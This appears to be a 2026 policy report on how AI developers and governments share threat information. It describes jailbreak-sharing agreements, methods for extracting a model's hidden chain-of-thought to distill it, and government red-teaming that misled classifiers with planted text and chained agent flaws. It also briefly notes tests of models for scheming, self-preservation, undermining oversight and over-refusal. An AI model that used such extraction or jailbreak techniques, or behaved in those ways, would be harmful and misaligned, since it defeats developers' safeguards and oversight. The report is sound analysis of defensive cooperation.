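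The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that had shared a threat report in October 2025 could therefore claim protection, but it couldn't have known that at the time. During that first lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that the legal risk had grown, particularly for sharing between private companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that the government's own AIS platform was less exposed because CISA had promised to keep it running even if the law lapsed.

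A stopgap funding bill moved the Act's expiry date again, to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). As of early December 2026, the Act is still in force but will expire within days unless Congress renews it. Information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected afterwards.

The dispute over renewing the information-sharing law is mostly about the agency CISA, not information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes limits on the agency, whose past practices he considers a threat to free speech. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House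 version of the bill contained one. An unrelated dispute could also hold up an antitrust exemption for AI developers, particularly if Congress wrote it to expire.

### What the audits found

The Act requires inspectors general to report every two years on the government's sharing, so AIS has a longer public record than almost any comparable system. The figures in this table come from DHS OIG's 2025 audit.

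| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The Act's legal protections were in force throughout, so they were not enough to keep organisations in the system. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and retain participants. The count somewhat exaggerates the decline, because organisations can receive AIS data through an ISAC or a commercial security product without connecting to the system itself.

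The volume figures depend heavily on a few contributors. In 2022 a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, and the total collapsed. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the public feed and 83% of the federal one. That is about 4.4 million indicators in each feed, probably the same ones counted twice. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a rise of about 40% from 2023 instead of a tenfold increase.

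Even these totals may be unreliable. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not verify CISA's claim that volume had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, because the documents CISA gave them were incomplete and contradictory. CISA staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor for the number.

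Most participants only received information. In 2017, 2 of 188 contributed any indicators, and in 2018, 9 of 252 did. This is the free-rider problem described in the previous section, although unwillingness isn't the only explanation. Smaller agencies and companies told the auditors that they lacked the staff to convert their reports to the format AIS uses. Some federal agencies were willing to share with American companies but not with the foreign participants on the same feed. CISA had trouble finding staff too. The manager of AIS spent half her time on the program in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

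When DHS OIG asked 17 participants about the indicators from 2017 and 2018, 11 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and 5 called the programme effective or helpful. An indicator might be an address with no explanation of why it was dangerous or whether it still was. Participants interviewed for the 2022 audit had the same complaint. Some had also received warnings about harmless addresses, and blocking those would have cut off legitimate traffic.

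CISA has since added a score that shows how far it can corroborate an indicator. The private companies interviewed for the 2025 audit found AIS useful and effective. But only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave any feedback. These companies had also stayed while many others left, so they were likely to be among the more satisfied.

AIS costs an average of $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024. None of these audits measured how many attacks it stops, so they can't show whether it is good value. The 2022 audit gives one example of a benefit. After the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in widely used software, shared indicators led government analysts to study the malware and trace its origins. Through its classified service, CISA sent 2,315 indicators and defensive measures to a few infrastructure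 companies in 2023. It stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it decided that their successes did not justify the technology and labour costs.

The joint report by the IC OIG and its counterparts is more favourable. It concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, that policies were sufficient and that agencies shared information promptly and adequately. However, it mainly checks whether agencies did what the Act requires, and an agency can meet every requirement and still share indicators that few people use.

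### Shared fingerprints of terrorist content

Social media companies use a closed system to share information about terrorist content. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which maintains a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company removes a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database, and other members can then find copies on their own services without receiving the video. Each member decides whether to remove a match.

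GIFCT's transparency report of July 2020 counted about 300,000 unique hashes. Members had labelled 72% of them as glorifying terrorist acts, a much vaguer category than an imminent threat. Outsiders could read these totals but couldn't check the labels against the underlying images and videos. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that arrangements of this kind let a few large companies set rules for much of the internet without enough outside scrutiny, and that one company's mistake can spread to all the others.

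The same could happen with jailbreaks. If one developer labels a set of prompts as an attack and five others train their filters on it, their models could all refuse legitimate chemistry questions that resemble those prompts. The affected users would have no way to find out why. However, GIFCT's report shows that an exchange can publish its size and the categories of its contents without giving attackers anything useful.

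### How far the comparison holds

Some of what AI developers share is very similar to what banks share. If a criminal group uses one developer's chatbot to write malware, the group's account details and network addresses can help another developer find it. The AIS record applies fairly directly to this kind of data, and suggests that it needs an explanation attached and goes out of date quickly.

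Jailbreaks are harder to act on than malicious addresses, which a bank can block in minutes, or software flaws, which a company can patch. Retraining a model to resist a jailbreak takes longer and can make the model refuse harmless requests. Adding a filter is quicker, but the filter can miss a reworded version of the same jailbreak. Social media companies faced a milder form of the problem of variants after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, when GIFCT members added hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the gunman's video. Text is easier to alter than video, and an AI model can produce the variants.

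A jailbreak report also reveals more about its sender than a report of a malicious address does. The address contains almost nothing about the bank that found it, so an ISAC can remove the bank's name without making the warning less useful. The details about safeguards that make a jailbreak report useful to another developer also show how the sender's defences work. If the sender removes them, the recipient gets a warning without enough context to act on, which is the problem 11 of the 17 AIS participants described. Developers therefore find it much harder than banks do to protect themselves and still inform the recipient.

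The Frontier Model Forum is small enough that an engineer who receives a puzzling report can ask the sender what it means, whereas AIS sends millions of indicators between organisations that mostly don't know each other. Being able to ask should reduce problems with missing context and false alarms. The exchange would still depend on a few contributors, though, and this could be a worse problem in a group of six. If one developer found most of the serious jailbreaks and then lost interest in sharing them, the exchange could shrink as suddenly as AIS did in 2022.

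## What developers report about sharing with each other

Most of what outsiders know about the Frontier Model Forum's exchange comes from the Forum itself. It has published a fair amount about what its six members may share, but very little about what they have shared. Several accounts describe one case, the members' response to Chinese developers copying their models, but these accounts seem at first to contradict each other.

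### What the members agreed to share

Before the March 2025 agreement, the Frontier Model Forum held briefings on the main lessons from several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and from OpenAI's published reports on misuse of its models. It also helped notify researchers doing the same work at other member companies. This was less risky than the later agreement, since the briefings drew on publications and can't have given away many secrets. They probably helped mainly by getting warnings to the right people, which can be hard. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI, for example, went unanswered.

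The agreement itself covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples are jailbreaks, other adversarial inputs and data poisoning.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to get into a model without authorisation or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack, how it works and technical signs of it.
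- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously.

The agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm would seem to fall outside it, however many users it hurts.

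Capabilities of concern are the most commercially sensitive of the three, because a developer that warns its competitors about a dangerous ability may also be telling them what its next model can do. The Forum has not said whether members share this information before a release, and the channel does not pass it to officials. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fitted a trend going back nearly two years, and should not have surprised policymakers as they did. He asked Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, which the head of an existing channel could be expected to prefer. His example still shows that members can know about a danger for some time without the government recognizing it.

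Meserole calls the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement", and all six members have signed it. The Forum has not listed the agreement's text among its publications, but it has set out the nine permitted uses of shared material. The table applies six of these uses to the earlier case of developer A's disguised chemical-weapon request, supposing that A tells developer B about it.

| Permitted use | What B could do with A's jailbreak |
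|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Add the prompts to an automated test of each new model |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to catch the disguise |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for accounts that have already tried it |
| Incident response | Plan what staff will do if someone uses it successfully |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its other products for the same weakness |

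The other three are threat intelligence, safety research and the writing of internal safety policies. B could not use A's material to make its own model better at chemistry, for example, or to advertise against A. These limits make it easier for A's lawyers to approve a report that reveals something about A's defences. They would be hard to enforce, though. An engineer at B who has learned how A's filters work can't forget it when designing a commercial product, and the Frontier Model Forum describes no audit of how recipients use the material or penalty for misusing it.

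### What they say they have shared

Eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single example because the company receiving it can run the whole collection against its model, see which kinds of attack succeed and use them to train a filter. But the Forum did not say how many of the prompts were new to the companies receiving them, so the repositories could consist of old, widely known jailbreaks.

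Members also used the exchange to work on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A pharmacology student and a poisoner could ask how a toxin damages cells in identical words. The Forum has drawn on shared information to write practice documents on what models should answer in biology and cybersecurity, and to build datasets for testing the models. This work goes further than passing on warnings because it brings competitors closer to a common policy on what to refuse. If all six adopt that policy, a user refused by one member's chatbot can't simply switch to a more lenient one from another member, even if the request is legitimate.

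The Frontier Model Forum promised to say more about these resources later in 2026. As of September, its *Publications* page had nothing specifically on dual-use prompts, although a July paper on testing models in several languages covered the same CBRN and cyber risks. The page also listed no progress update on information sharing after February's. Some of the material may never become public, since the Forum considers part of what it plans to distribute too sensitive for open release.

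In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any. Its published accounts don't include the number of findings shared, how many of the six contributed anything, how long members took to fix a flaw after hearing of it, or an estimate of attacks prevented. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, had concluded in November 2025 that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. Later documents describe the permitted uses but not the results.

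A simple total would not be very informative, as the AIS figures showed, because five hundred jailbreaks could be five hundred wordings of one trick. The effect on the recipients' models would be more useful to know. Suppose A's disguise worked on B's chatbot in 35 of 100 attempts before B heard of it, and in 2 of 100 after B adjusted its filter. That is a concrete improvement, but a very small one if a reworded version still works in 30 of 100 attempts. The Forum's sentence would be true whether or not the reworded version still worked.

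B might have made even a large and lasting improvement without the exchange, because its own testers might have found the disguise the following week. The companies could measure this fairly easily if each recipient recorded, for every jailbreak it receives, whether its staff already knew of it and whether it worked on the current model. The exchange adds little if B already knew 90 of 100 jailbreaks, but a good deal if it knew only 10 and most of the other 90 worked. Percentages like these would be of almost no use to attackers. Prevented attacks are much harder to count, because a person who is blocked once may succeed with different wording an hour later.

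The Forum may have good reasons for publishing so little. With six members, even quarterly totals might let competitors guess whose model had problems, and staff may send fewer reports if they expect each one to become a statistic. But the progress update is only weak evidence that the exchange makes anyone safer, though it is good evidence that the exchange operates. Updates written by a body's own staff tend to describe what worked, and outsiders cannot tell whether this one left out failed fixes or members that received findings without sharing any.

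### Members and would-be members

The Forum has not added any members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, judging by its news announcements up to September 2026. Meserole named the same six member companies in June, and Just Security noted in the summer that SpaceXAI and all startups and smaller developers were still not members.

Companies may be able to take part without joining the Frontier Model Forum. In February the Forum announced a trial with non-members, and in May it was still working on the trial and exploring what it could share with governments. By September it had not announced an outside participant. The delay is understandable because the existing members spent a year settling the scope and legal protections among themselves, and a newcomer would have to accept terms it did not help write.

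The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported in September 2026 that these three Forum members intend to set up a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they modeled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Nothing reported so far suggests that the new body would circulate jailbreaks, but it could still affect the Forum's exchange, for instance by setting a common standard for when a company must tell others about an incident, which the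 Forum's voluntary agreement doesn't do.

### How distillation became a shared problem

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when a company does it to a competitor's model, at scale and against the terms of service. The company opens accounts, sends many carefully chosen questions, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers.

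The most valuable material for someone copying a model is its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide this reasoning from users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes several ways to extract it. A copier can ask the model for every step of the solution to a hard science problem, give it a draft of the reasoning to correct, or have it grade another model's answers and explain the grades. In a more elaborate method, the copier trains a second system to tell the original model's answers from those of the copier's own model, then adjusts its own model until that system can no longer tell them apart.

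All these requests can be innocent. Teachers ask for worked solutions, and programmers routinely use one model to grade another. A developer therefore can't identify a copier from a single conversation and has to look for patterns across many accounts. Information from other companies might help with this, because a copier banned by one developer can move to another, perhaps with the same payment details or list of questions.

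The Forum treats distillation as a safety problem because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model's weights, criminals can run it on their own machines, where nobody can monitor or ban them. This danger is real, but the members also have a commercial reason to object, since they spend heavily on research and the copier sells a cheaper product made from it. Both safety and commercial interest give members reason to stop distillation, so they ought to find it easier to cooperate on than jailbreaks, where a company may be content to see a rival's flaw stay unfixed.

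Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made public disclosures in February 2026. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 12 February, the day OpenAI wrote to a House committee on competition with China. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google had tracked more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and replicate its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, and that its systems had countered them automatically.

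In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer might also reach. SecurityBrief Asia reported, citing the company, that one proxy network, a service that hides where traffic comes from, had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another could take its place.

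These figures come from the companies that were copied, which decide for themselves what counts as an attempt. Google counted prompts and Anthropic counted exchanges, so Anthropic's much larger number doesn't show that Claude was a more popular target.

### Detecting copiers and stopping them

SecurityBrief Asia reported that by February Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), published on 6 April, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by ICLE, a law and economics research centre that wants looser rules on cooperation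 between competitors.

Two months later, Meserole described much more limited sharing to Congress. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said "We have not had a conversation" about how to counter it. Just Security went further that summer, writing that US companies were not collaborating at all to stop the copying.

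Most of the conflict between Bloomberg's report and Meserole's testimony disappears once detection is separated from joint action. Suppose developer A notices 3,000 accounts sending the same physics questions in the same order. A describes the pattern to B, which finds 500 similar accounts in its own records and bans them. The companies have shared information to detect copying, as Bloomberg reported, but B has acted alone. Joint action would be an agreement that each will refuse any customer the other has banned, or that both will demand identity documents from heavy users. Meserole's testimony means that the Forum's members had not even discussed such measures there. Bloomberg wrote in its headline that the companies were uniting to "combat" copying, but its sources described detection.

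A smaller discrepancy remains between talking about how to identify distillation, which could mean comparing general methods, and Anthropic's technical indicators, which sound like specific data on specific accounts. Companies may have sent the indicators directly to one another, which Meserole's answer doesn't exclude because he was careful to speak only for the Forum. Or members may have exchanged them through the Forum, and he was describing the legal caution around the exchange rather than its full extent. The public evidence supports the view that some detection data passed between companies by at least one route, but it doesn't show how much, or whether it led to any bans.

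The Just Security article is right about joint action, but its broad wording could suggest that the companies shared nothing. Its writers had a bill to promote and Meserole wanted clearer antitrust guidance, so both had some reason to stress what the law was preventing. Their legal explanation still fits the facts better than a lack of interest would. The companies wanted to stop the copying and had a signed agreement and a staffed organisation to work through, but they did not discuss how to stop it.

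A company can do a good deal without coordinating with others. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, told the same hearing that Google had taken down a proxy network called IPIDEA in January, disrupting more than 500 threat actors who used it for distillation or to hide their location. Because a proxy network's customers attack many companies, the takedown presumably helped Google's competitors too, without requiring their agreement.

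The copying may have continued. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Fable came out in June, months after Anthropic had publicly named Moonshot as a copier. If Kratsios is right, detection and bans did not stop Moonshot from copying a new model, though it might have copied more without them. It is unclear from the accusation whether any other company had information that would have helped.

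Meserole told the hearing that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six, and that he did not think the change was unrelated to distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cyber skills alone, with freely downloadable models trailing closed ones by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026. Neither comparison isolates the effect of distillation. Chinese developers also do their own research, read everyone else's and buy more computing power, any of which could narrow the gap. So even perfect cooperation against distillation might restore only part of the lead.

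If their lawyers allowed it, the companies could share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests these categories, according to Just Security. Hashes would protect A's customers, because B could look for matches without seeing the text, but a standard hash changes completely if the copier alters one word. Patterns of behaviour are harder to disguise but more likely to implicate innocent users. A university group that tests many models with thousands of identical reasoning problems would look much like a copier, and if one developer shared its suspicion with the others, the group could lose access to all their models at once.

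### What OpenAI and Anthropic published about each other

Two developers can also test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025, outside the Forum's exchange. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models through the ordinary API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Both companies published their results that August.

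| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, ability to undermine oversight | Obeying the operator's instructions over the user's, resistance to jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Favourable results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | The Claude models were good at keeping to the operator's instructions |
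| Unfavourable results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks | The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions in some tests, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. OpenAI's staff presented this as a trade-off, since a model that refuses most questions makes few errors but isn't very useful.

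Unlike the Forum's updates, the exercise produced specific findings about named models, some of them embarrassing. Because the models were on sale, outside researchers could try similar tests, though not with the safeguards relaxed. Anthropic and OpenAI also each looked for behaviour that the other's own tests might have missed, which is the main reason to ask a competitor to test a model.

The scores are less reliable as a ranking because each company knew its own models best and had designed its tests while working on them. A model can do badly on an unfamiliar test because it is unsafe, or because it misunderstands an artificial scenario that the other company's models handle better.

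ICLE points out that the exercise covered only publicly released models, and cites a legal analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may discourage companies from going further. Ordinary commercial secrecy could explain this limit just as well, since neither company would want its main competitor testing an unfinished product. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, before the results came out, so the published tests did not cover OpenAI's newest model. A finding about an unreleased model would have been more useful, because the developer could still have changed the model before anyone used it.

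## Case reports of testing with government institutes

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, developers that work with government institutes have described specific improvements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe flaws that the institutes found and the fixes that followed.

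### What each side hands over

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes much more than customers get, because an institute that can only type requests and read the responses learns whether an attack worked, but not which safeguard failed or how close the others came to stopping it.

| | OpenAI and CAISI | OpenAI and UK AISI | Anthropic and both institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Classifiers that block jailbreaks of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
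| What the developer supplied | Early access to the product | Safeguard prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, the written reasoning of its monitoring models | Safeguard prototypes, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design details, records of known flaws, live classifier scores |
| What the institute reported | Two new vulnerabilities and a working attack | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | A range of vulnerabilities, with no total given |

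Testers use versions of a model without safeguards to find out what it can do. If even these versions can't give useful help with a pathogen, an attacker would gain little from a jailbreak. If they can, testers develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Testers learn from the policy guidance which answers the developer means to block, so they don't report a permitted answer as a flaw.

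The developers get advice as well as vulnerability reports. Anthropic credits the institutes with testing its assumptions about how much evidence a safeguard needs and how fast the company could respond to an attack. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as a way both to help developers and to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks.

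If information had leaked from UK AISI in the summer of 2025, it could have exposed the safeguard designs of two competing companies at once, rather than the single flaw that a leaked jailbreak exposes.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks for a user on a computer, including on websites where the user has logged in. CAISI's team used its early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release in July 2025. The team found two new vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

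CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block their use. Its testers then combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents and got past those protections about half the time. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The two vulnerabilities were of a kind common in ordinary software, and a software tester who knew little about AI might have dismissed them as harmless. This supports the companies' argument that the institutes' mixed teams find things other testers miss. The quick repair may be weak evidence of how fast a developer can train a model to resist a jailbreak. An attack with several steps fails if the developer blocks any one of them. OpenAI didn't say which step it blocked, and it may have fixed only the two software vulnerabilities.

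OpenAI also didn't say how many attempts the 50% figure was based on. Five successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, while fifty in a hundred would narrow the range to 40% to 60%. Any rate in these ranges would be serious for an attack that lets a stranger impersonate the user. OpenAI didn't give a success rate after the fix, which would have been more informative.

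### UK AISI's reports on biological misuse

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings.

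OpenAI staff assessed more than a dozen detailed reports and decided what to do about each. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of OpenAI's classifiers. The company didn't say how many of the reported flaws it had fully fixed. Several were in the product's configuration, where harmful material could pass in or out without triggering moderation. Testers with only the bare model would have missed these.

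According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI could still find them, but OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finding one.

OpenAI had switched off its banning system for UK AISI's testers. They could also read the monitoring models' reasoning, which attackers can't. This access helped them find flaws faster, but some of those flaws would have been very hard to find without it. A dozen reports from testers with this access may therefore include flaws that criminals could not have used.

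Bans may also be a weaker defence than OpenAI suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a jailbreak takes 400 attempts to develop, that moderation flags one attempt in 20, and that five flags bring a ban. Each account then lasts about 100 attempts, so the attacker needs four accounts. The companies accused of copying Claude allegedly ran thousands of accounts, so a well-organised attacker could surely manage four. To stop this attacker, OpenAI would have to recognise that the accounts belonged to the same person.

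### Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers before and after deployment. They found ways to mislead the classifiers with planted text, to disguise harmful requests, and to hide harmful material inside harmless-looking content. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection in response to others.

One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attack, because it decided that patching that jailbreak alone would leave the underlying weakness in place. This is probably the most valuable result in either company's account, since the new design should also stop reworded versions of the jailbreak. The institutes also built software that refined a weak jailbreak through repeated trials into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to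 improve its safeguards when it published its account, which suggests that a developer can describe a finding in general terms before the repair is complete.

Anthropic's account contains fewer figures than OpenAI's. It gives no success rates, repair times or total number of vulnerabilities, and it doesn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. It shows that the testing changed the product, but not by how much.

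### Whether the institutes made the difference

The companies chose which cases to describe and had little reason to announce a collaboration that found nothing. The institutes are unlikely to contradict the companies, because they rely on them for access. UK AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for details in its short statement.

Press coverage adds little independent support. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* mostly retells the two posts, sometimes inaccurately. It reports that OpenAI's engineers first thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless, whereas OpenAI attributes that mistake to CAISI.

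The testing also had no comparison group. OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totaling more than 5,000 hours, and some of those testers may have found the same flaws as UK AISI. The more of the institute's dozen flaws they found independently, the less its special access contributed. OpenAI could work out the overlap from its own records. Anthropic argues that public bug bounties produce many varied reports while expert teams find subtler flaws, which is plausible, but it gives no figures on overlap either.

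These accounts are still much better evidence than the Forum's one-sentence claim about its exchange. The ChatGPT Agent case has a named product, a measured attack and a repair made within a day of the report. OpenAI is very unlikely to have fixed the same flaws that day without the report, though another tester might have found them a month later.

### From two memoranda to five developers

CAISI's access depends on agreements that have changed since NIST announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Those two memoranda also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024), they were not legally binding, so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking the law.

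The Trump administration later renegotiated these agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST hasn't given a date, but the new terms reflect the AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the renegotiation took place between that month and May 2026.

On 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It described the main terms of CAISI's agreements:

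- CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.
- Any changes to a product are voluntary.

Under the third term, a developer that gives a model to CAISI may also be showing it to other agencies. NIST didn't list those agencies in the announcement.

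By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, including some of unreleased models. NIST didn't say how many uncovered a flaw or led a developer to change anything, so the total measures activity rather than results, much as the number of indicators did for the government's AIS feed. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) similarly argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its tests change what companies release.

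SecureWorld also overstated participation when it wrote that every major US frontier developer now took part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models in late June. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and xAI doesn't, so each could learn of some flaws through a channel the other lacked.

CAISI is a fragile institution to hold this much confidential material. It has no permanent legal standing, and SecureWorld reports that White House officials forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to his former employer, Anthropic. A developer deciding how much to reveal has to consider who might run CAISI next year.

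### The 2026 executive order

President Trump delayed an order on reviewing advanced models because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, then signed a slimmed-down version a few weeks later, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Order 14409, dated 2 June 2026, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

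It sets up a second route for testing, separate from CAISI's agreements, which works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules apply.

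The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also makes CAISI less central to the system. In May, NIST had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. A month later, the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the new framework, and gave the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a consulting role. The new test covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to work such as UK AISI's on biological safeguards.

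Classification could make findings harder to use, because an engineer without a security clearance can't read a classified report, even one about a safeguard the engineer wrote. Under the order, officials must share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they decide when that is.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The Federation proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would provide a second opinion without making the findings public, but it would take longer and add another organisation that could leak them.

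The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what developers had agreed to keep secret or from whom.

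Two reports disagree about how voluntary the order's framework is. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The first is right about the legal text. But the government put export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order, and other developers will have noticed that it can keep a model off the market without a licensing requirement.

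### Britain's access

UK AISI normally tested American models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers, until the US government intervened in September 2026.

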